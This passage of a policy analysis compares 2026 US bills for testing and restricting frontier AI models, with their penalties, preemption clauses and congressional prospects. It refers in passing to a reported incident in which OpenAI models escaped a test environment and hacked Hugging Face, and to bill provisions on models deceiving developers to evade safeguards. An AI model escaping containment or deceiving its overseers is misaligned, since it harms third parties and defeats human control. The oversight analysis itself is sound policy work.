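Neither system gives companies a good way to appeal, although a court would presumably have to impose any fine under S. 2938. By its terms, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and a company that "voluntarily" delays a model has no formal decision to challenge. Export controls are even harder to challenge, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but that is a narrower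 case, and it may take longer than the company can afford to keep its product off the market.

S. 2938 would clearly treat developers more equally than Commerce did. It would put the same duty on every developer above the threshold, including developers of open-weight models. Commerce restricted one company's models and reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking ability. The bill would reduce favoritism but not rule it out, because DOE could still ask one company for its chatbot's weights and another for a short description.

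A statute also lasts longer. The next president could revoke the June order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, but repealing S. 2938 would take another act of Congress. The program would still expire after seven years, and a hostile administration could understaff it and make few requests.

The power behind the June letter may outlast the order and the accord because it comes from export law. A future president could revoke the June order and still send another company the same kind of letter. Loesel warned in May that once the government has a way to delay models, later administrations will use it for political purposes.

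S. 2938 doesn't limit the Commerce Department's export powers, so a developer could submit its model to DOE, supply every document DOE requested, launch lawfully and still lose access to its foreign customers three days later. To prevent this, Congress would have to add rules for emergency restrictions, such as requiring a published reason, a time limit and prompt court review. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review for any such restriction, whichever law the government uses, and possibly a way for Congress to override the restriction.

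## Other frontier AI testing bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several other testing bills in 2026, and most would go further than S. 2938. They would put the Commerce Department in charge of testing instead of DOE and let officials stop a dangerous model. Some would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Much of this legislation responds to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dozens of bills would regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but only a handful deal with testing or stopping frontier models.

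### The main proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revision.

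Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on the same day, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the revised FRONTIER Act and judges SAFE the strongest.

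| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | Can the government block a model? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | DOE | No | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER, Obernolte–Trahan version (July 2026) | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Yes, by emergency order | Bars new state duties in three areas |
| FRONTIER, Trahan revision (November 2026) | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
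| SAFE draft (late 2026) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, before release or in an emergency | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR (December 2026) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, no release without approval | Stronger state laws survive |

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would have access to a model 45 days before release. In July, Warner published a wider package that included pre-release safety testing, rules for data centers and a fund for workers, according to Settra's *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026).

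The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is mainly about shutting systems down. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### Which developers the bills cover

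The July version of FRONTIER uses the same threshold as S. 2938, 10^26 operations, but varies the duties of developers above it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these duties grow with a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Both figures include the company's affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
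|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

These tiers would burden a startup that fine-tunes a covered open model much less than S. 2938 would. The startup would at most have to publish a report on the model and tell the government about serious incidents.

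But the tiers depend on money, and a cheap model can still be dangerous. A laboratory that had spent $900 million over three years would not need a safety framework, audit or verifier, even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government could still issue an emergency order, because that power covers every frontier developer, but it would be less likely to learn of the problem in time.

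The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also settles some questions that S. 2938 leaves open. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, so a model that took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to pretrain would clearly become a frontier model once reinforcement learning added more than 4 × 10^24. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the bill.

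FRONTIER handles changes to the threshold badly. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise it by regulation but not lower it. Yet the bill requires this official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build dangerous models with less computation. S. 2938 would require DOE to get Congress's approval for any new definition, which is slower but would allow the definition to cover smaller models.

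### From Energy to Commerce

FRONTIER, SAFE, MONITOR and Warner's bill would all put Commerce, which already has CAISI, in charge, but they differ on who should do the testing. None of the main testing bills after S. 2938 would put DOE in charge.

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would see models during development without waiting for the companies to send them. This would take many more people than CAISI has. Placing five evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would require 30, about the center's entire staff.

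FRONTIER and MONITOR rely instead on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the July FRONTIER text, a private group applying to be an IVO must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. A very large developer then hires a licensed IVO, which continuously assesses the developer's risk management and can access unredacted records at any time. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

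An IVO mainly judges whether a company's safety framework, monitoring and precautions are good enough, whereas DOE would test the model itself. An IVO would presumably look at test results and might run its own tests, but the July bill does not require a fixed government test of every model before release.

Developers choose and pay their verifiers, so an IVO with a reputation for strictness might lose customers to a more lenient one. To counter this, FRONTIER would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions. The IVO could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't carry out, which gives it a reason to document problems. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress each year on whether IVOs were independent.

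In September, Schiff seemed to favor something closer to SAFE's design. Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. MONITOR's reliance on private verifiers doesn't rule out such monitors, since an IVO could put its own staff inside a company.

Warner's 45-day testing period would fill a gap in S. 2938, which sets no minimum time for testing. If a laboratory planned to launch on 1 May, the board would have access from 17 March. The June executive order allows up to 30 days before release to trusted partners.

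### From participation to the power to block

S. 2938 would let a laboratory release a new model even if testers found that it would give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the laboratory's IVO would refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend its release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Under SAFE, the model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under MONITOR, the laboratory would need approval to release any advanced model, whether or not it was dangerous.

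A laboratory can therefore release its model under FRONTIER unless the Secretary steps in, but under MONITOR it has to wait for the government to act. An understaffed regulator may miss a dangerous model under FRONTIER or hold up a harmless one under MONITOR. MONITOR's approach is safer if testers are reliable, but they're still poor at detecting scheming. MONITOR would also face a harder First Amendment challenge than a duty to take part in tests. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. That seems a bit strong, since the administration's reviews are largely secret and officially voluntary.

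FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

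The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this is a lower bar than the word "imminent" suggests, because the risk has to be present but the disaster could be years away. Under that reading, the Secretary could restrict any model that already poses a material risk of catastrophe. A court might require more urgency, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

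The bill's benchmark for adequate safety is also open to argument. An IVO asks whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Roughly:

precautions are adequate if expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × damage

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes, although many people would reject a 1 percent chance of a disaster that size. The definition also leaves unclear how to weigh deaths against economic gains, and whether it matters that the benefits go mostly to people who don't bear the risk.

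FRONTIER would give developers better protection than Anthropic had when Commerce restricted its models in June. An emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. The developer could then request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could go to federal court.

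The July bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose, but it could still use them for other stated reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military. An administration that wanted to avoid the hearing might therefore give one of those reasons instead.

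The exclusive power would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which gives shutdown authority to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both, it would have to decide which department was in charge. The Kill Switch Act appears to have a broader trigger, because a system can be *capable* of catastrophic harm without being likely to cause any. The government could also restrict a system without shutting it down, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network defended the bill by arguing that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The comparison works less well for open-weight models, because officials can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

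Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

### Penalties and delays

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, while FRONTIER makes that amount the maximum for violations of its ordinary duties. FRONTIER calls its fines civil penalties and applies them to each violation, which settles two of the questions S. 2938 leaves to courts. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce them.

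Ignoring an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so willfully would be a crime. A laboratory whose new model earns $5 million a day in profit might still make money after paying the minimum fine under S. 2938, but it would lose money if fined $10 million a day.

SAFE also includes civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule to recover its losses from OpenAI, whereas fines under S. 2938 would go to the government.

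SAFE's biggest drawback is how long most of it would take to apply. The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other duties would start 18 months after enactment. Suppose a new Congress passed each bill on 1 March 2027:

- DOE would have to open its program under S. 2938 by 30 May 2027.
- Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks under the July FRONTIER text by 1 March 2028.
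- Most of SAFE's duties would begin on 1 September 2028.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only six or seven months. If a closed model were released on the day SAFE became law, open-weight models could match its hacking ability almost a year before most of SAFE's duties applied. The government needs time to write standards and hire evaluators, and S. 2938's 90 days look unrealistic. But Congress could require companies to hand over their own test results immediately, since that would need little preparation.

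### What states could still do

S. 2938 doesn't mention state law. States could therefore keep their own AI safety rules, unless a company couldn't comply with both state and federal rules or a state rule obstructed DOE's program.

The June draft that became FRONTIER would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

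According to Trahan's summary, this clause is "aimed at" laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It is unclear how a ban on *new* duties would affect existing laws, and a company would probably argue that the ban displaced them.

Hashim and colleagues compared three bills and found that, by December, none would override stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. States could then set higher safety standards than Congress, though a company selling nationwide might have to follow several sets of rules.

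### Models used inside companies

The July hack happened during an internal evaluation, which S. 2938's ban on deployment wouldn't cover. The bill also has no rule about when a company may use a new model in its own research.

The July FRONTIER text goes further, requiring a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must also report catastrophic risks from that use. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents. These include loss of control, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Secretary can also issue emergency orders restricting development and internal use.

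In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed to add language on containment, meaning ways to keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

SAFE would have government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally. It would also let CAISI require a company to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. For example, CAISI could limit how much computing power a company's AI systems use to design their successors. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

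These limits address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then speed up the work further. A company could make dangerous progress this way without releasing anything, so a test before public release would come too late. But limits on progress are much harder to write than a testing duty. CAISI would have to decide how to measure "growth in capabilities", and a company could use a different benchmark to show slower progress.

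The more modest Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI only track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This resembles the study of "automated AI development capabilities" that S. 2938 assigns to DOE.

### The Senate frameworks

Two other Senate efforts are harder to compare with S. 2938. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has offered a framework rather than a bill, so developers can't yet tell exactly whom it would cover or what the penalties would be. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar hadn't published their draft by 6 December. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week.

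A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), gives a useful standard for judging the draft when it appears. The coalition asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluation of models before internal and external deployment, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE would do all three. S. 2938 would provide independent testing and let states go further, but it sets no safety standards and doesn't require testing before internal use.

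### What S. 2938 still asks for

S. 2938 remains unusual because it would let the government ask a developer to hand over its model's weights, training data and code. The July FRONTIER Act would instead give a private verifier access to unredacted materials. SAFE's evaluators would work inside the company, where they could in principle study the weights without taking a copy.

Leaving the weights with the company would give foreign spies one fewer place to steal them from and the developer less reason to sue over its trade secrets. But with its own copy, DOE could ask secret questions about nuclear weapons on a classified computer, whereas an evaluator using the company's machines would have to keep those questions from leaking. Access to training data would also help DOE find out where a dangerous ability came from, which is difficult to learn from a company's safety framework.

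S. 2938 would also cover more kinds of harm than FRONTIER, which concentrates on mass casualties and damage above $1 billion. Under S. 2938, DOE would also have to examine threats to jobs, competition and civil liberties, and prepare options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. FRONTIER's emergency orders would let the government halt a company's work on a frontier model for months at a time, but not take ownership of the company.

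## Support, opposition and prospects in Congress

By 6 December 2026, S. 2938 had little time left to pass. It had three backers in the Senate and had not received a committee vote, and the House had scheduled its last day in session for 17 December. Congress is much more likely to pass a testing law in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That law would probably be a different bill, and President Trump could veto it.

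### Fourteen months in the Commerce Committee

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to the Congressional Record index, govinfo's *BLACKBURN, MARSHA (a Senator from Tennessee)*. She cosponsored two other AI bills that day, one on legal standards for AI products and one requiring reports on how AI affects jobs. In February, she had also backed a bill that would establish CAISI in law and have it write voluntary testing standards, so she supports both voluntary testing at Commerce and compulsory testing at DOE.

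Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Commerce Committee and only one cosponsor among the committee's 28 members. Chemical Facility Security News had thought Blackburn might have enough influence to get the bill considered there, since she sits on the committee and chairs a subcommittee.

The committee's chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, largely controls which bills it takes up, and he has different priorities. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he promotes his SANDBOX Act, meant to help companies use AI where outdated federal rules get in the way. He and Blackburn have clashed repeatedly over AI. On 30 September, he blocked her bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

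### The sponsors' push for a vote

In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. The week before, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their companies' products posed existential risks. In the letter, the senators cited recent hacking by AI agents and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported.

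Hawley made a gentler case to reporters. He told Roll Call that he welcomed the fact that the administration was already "doing some of this informally" and wanted to "put a little more process around it". Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* quotes him calling the bill "pretty modest". This is a shrewd approach to other Republicans, who could vote for the bill without criticizing Trump. But it undersells a bill that could force a company to hand over its model weights or pay at least $1 million a day. Opponents could also reply that a law is unnecessary if the informal reviews are working.

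On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents in a subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee, which has no control over S. 2938. Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for the bill, while Hawley promoted a planned bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans there emphasized competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China."

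One witness, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, wanted more than S. 2938 would provide. He recommended requiring evaluations during a model's development and internal use, with the evaluators embedded in the company.

Republican leaders were not preparing a vote on any testing bill. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he didn't see an AI proposal that was ready for a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. He said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

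The lack of a vote also suggests that an alarming incident is not enough to produce a law. Solender notes that recent Congresses have passed large bipartisan bills mostly after crises, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2026, senators went home without passing a bill despite hacking incidents and warnings from inside the companies. A disaster that injured people or shut down a hospital might have a different effect.

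### Cruz's objection on 29 September

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would give a new safety board access to frontier models 45 days before release. Unanimous consent allows a bill to pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but Cruz objected.

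According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He said federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He also said Congress shouldn't legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

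The complaint about haste was fair, because Warner's bill was so new that it didn't yet have a number. But Cruz was in a poor position to complain about secrecy, because he was negotiating his own AI bill with Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they hadn't published a draft.

Some of Cruz's objections would apply less to S. 2938, which gives officials less formal power than Warner's bill because DOE couldn't set binding standards or stop a release. But S. 2938 doesn't address state laws, so his objection on that point would apply in full.

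The episode also doesn't show how many senators oppose mandatory testing, because one objection defeats a unanimous consent request even if the other 99 senators agree. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner said he would keep pushing the bill.

Some Republicans doubted that any serious bill could pass soon. John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted Congress to require a "kill switch" that AI companies would control. He told Everett and Gold for *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably also in the lame-duck session that follows.

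### The dispute over state laws

The hardest issue in the Senate may be preemption rather than testing. In 2025, Cruz sought a multiyear moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. Blackburn negotiated softer wording with him, then rejected it, saying in a statement quoted by StateScoop that it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

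Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. That leaves room for a deal in which Congress sets strong federal rules and overrides some state ones. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a draft bill of this kind, which would have allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the bill might also have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

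S. 2938 would be a poor basis for a deal on preemption because it sets no safety standards. If its sponsors added preemption to win over Cruz, states would lose laws that impose duties on developers and get a federal research program in return. Most Democrats would probably refuse. Without preemption, the bill would offer little to Republicans who mainly want a single national rule.

### Companies, advocates and voters

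AI companies have supported federal legislation in general terms. When Sam Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to work with Congress on "legislation that materially raises the safety bar". The statement doesn't commit OpenAI to mandatory testing, let alone to giving DOE its model weights. Anthropic has gone further and proposed letting the government block dangerous models, though critics consider Anthropic's draft bill weak.

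Two days after the election, the industry group Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Companies that favor federal standards can still oppose a particular test, and some may see federal standards as a way to replace stricter state laws.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves. Twenty advocacy groups similarly wrote in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI, that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signers included AI safety organizations, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which has a conservative following.

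The letter asked for more than S. 2938 offers. Its signers included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which had welcomed the bill in 2025. The bill's likely supporters therefore have less reason to work for it now that stronger bills are available.

Free-market critics oppose even the modest version. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Reason objected to the bill on similar grounds. A testing deadline of 30 or 60 days would address much of that objection.

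According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), an October Reuters poll found that most US voters wanted the government to write new rules for AI, and that most thought Congress and the Trump administration weren't taking the risks seriously enough. These results concern regulation in general, so they are weak evidence of support for mandatory testing. A voter who wants "new rules" might mean protection for children, limits on data centers or help for people who lose their jobs. Support for testing might also fall if a poll question mentioned delayed products or government access to companies' trade secrets.

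### What the November elections change

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). Early the next morning, they had 53 Senate seats, counting two independents, and 220 House seats (Newsroom America, 2026, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*). Votes were still being counted, and the totals were expected to grow. In a letter of 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) put the Senate figure at "as many as 56". Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) also gave a maximum of 56 in the Senate, and up to 261 seats in the House.

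The difference matters both for reaching 60 votes in the Senate and for overriding a veto. If every member votes and all Democrats vote together, a testing bill would need this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed with 53 and 220 Democrats | Republicans needed with 56 and 261 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 7 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 14 | 11 |
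| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 70 | 29 |

If the Senate had 56 Democrats, Hawley could supply one of the four other votes needed to pass a bill. He already supports mandatory testing, so Democrats have a reason to consult him. This count assumes that all Democrats would vote together, which is optimistic. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found both parties internally divided on AI, although Democrats generally favored heavier regulation.

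Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, and the change of chair may matter almost as much as the votes. Cantwell, his likely successor, wants NIST to set standards for frontier models and wants government and third-party testers to test them continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her chairmanship would make a vote on mandatory testing much more likely but would hurt the prospects of S. 2938's DOE program. DOE's laboratories could still do part of the work, since a committee aide said that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might require national security expertise.

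In the House, Lori Trahan plans to push a bill that would have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she treats the midterm results as a call for AI rules and urges Democrats to act before the 2028 presidential election. She reads too much into the results. Hashim concluded that AI hadn't decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The measures he cites restricted data centers, and people can oppose a data center because of its noise without having any view on testing AI models.

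Democrats also have other AI priorities. Chuck Schumer, who expected to become majority leader, said after the election that he wanted to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centers. Hickenlooper asked Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen for a plan on AI safety from "day one", including support for third-party evaluation, and suggested a select committee on AI. A new committee could give senators more expertise, but it would take time to set up and might compete with Cantwell's committee for control of a testing bill.

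S. 2938 lapses in early January. If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduce it, Blumenthal will be in the majority and better placed to get it a hearing. Its provisions probably have their best chance of passing as part of a larger bill. For example, the power to request a model's weights would fit easily into a testing program at the Commerce Department.

### The president's veto

Trump has opposed mandatory rules for AI more strongly than most Republicans in Congress. In September, he called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail the technology needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". When asked that month why technology executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

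Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it because he hates losing, may replace the advisers he blames for the election, and will face less opposition from AI companies that are preparing for a possible Democratic president. This is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that Trump is changing his mind. Three days after the election, he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. On 3 December, his task force was still setting deadlines under the voluntary White House accord.

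Hashim is more convincing about the votes in Congress. A Republican who saw colleagues lose in states such as Kansas and Texas has less reason to defer to Trump. Hashim also argues that lawmakers will be less afraid of the AI industry's political money, but one of his examples is a loss by the industry group Leading the Future in South Carolina, in the only competitive race it entered that night.

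Overriding a veto would be difficult even with the larger majorities. Democrats would need 11 of 44 Republican senators and 29 of 174 House Republicans to vote against their president. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could create that much support. He also suggests that Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that Congress has to pass every year.

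The annual defense bill is the obvious candidate to carry a testing mandate, because a president who vetoes it also holds up military policy. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 over several unrelated disputes, and Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties. But those majorities depended on the bill's broad support. If Democrats added a mandate that most Republicans disliked, they could lose the votes needed to override a veto.

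### The politics of a contract condition

An administration can add a testing condition to federal contracts without a vote in Congress. GSA's AI clause took about seven months to go from first draft to mandatory use in new contracts. Companies commented on the drafts and got some changes, but no senator could block the clause by objecting on the floor. If GSA proposed a testing condition in January 2027 and took as long, the condition would apply by about August.

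A purchasing rule might also be easier for Trump to accept than a mandate. He could present it as careful buying rather than regulation, and he would keep control of it. He has said that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", which suggests that he objects less to using power over AI companies than to having Congress tell him when to use it.

There are good reasons to doubt that he would choose a testing condition, though. The administration's best-known AI contract term was meant to remove Anthropic's safety limits. Agencies want the newest models quickly, and CAISI has about 30 people to test them. The companies in the White House accord would complain if the president praised their voluntary commitments and then required testing of the same models.

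Congress could write a testing condition for contracts itself. The defense bill would be a natural place for it because Congress already uses that bill to set the Pentagon's contracting rules, and one such rule, section 889, also applies to other agencies. Republicans who dislike regulating private companies may accept a rule about what the military buys. The version of the bill pending in July 2026 would have limited the Pentagon's supply chain designations, but it's unclear whether the final version will include a testing condition.

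If Congress misses that chance, the next defense bill will probably not become law until around December 2027. Agencies would then need time to write the rules, so vendors might not face the condition until well into 2028.

A condition set by executive action could start sooner than one in the defense bill, but it might not last. Trump could drop it if a company he favored complained, and his successor could drop it in January 2029. A vendor that expects it to be dropped may do as little as possible to comply. A condition in the defense bill would stay in force until Congress repealed it or it expired.

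### Which route is likelier in 2027

A narrow contract condition, under which an agency has a model tested before buying it, is somewhat more likely than a statutory mandate to take effect in 2027. The administration could adopt one under existing procurement law, and GSA's clause already lets agencies run their own tests. A reasonable estimate of the chance that one takes effect that year is about 35 percent. The chance would be much lower if CAISI got no more staff, because agencies would wait a long time for models they want.

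A mandate faces more obstacles. Suppose Congress has a 55 percent chance of passing one in 2027, and such a bill has a 35 percent chance of becoming law, with Trump's signature or over his veto. The overall chance is then about 19 percent. The first figure assumes that Democrats end up with about 56 senators and settle their disagreement over preemption. The second assumes that Trump stays hostile but might accept the mandate if it is part of a bill he needs. A serious AI disaster would raise both figures, probably by enough to make a mandate the more likely route.

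Most of that 19 percent comes from bills that would put the Commerce Department in charge. The chance that Congress enacts S. 2938 roughly as written, with the Department of Energy running the tests but unable to block a release, is probably below 3 percent.

A broad contract condition, which would require vendors to submit every frontier model they release, is also unlikely. Companies would oppose it nearly as much as a mandate, and a court might find that the president had exceeded his purchasing powers. Congress could remove that doubt by writing the condition into law, but if it had the votes for such a broad rule, it might pass a mandate instead.
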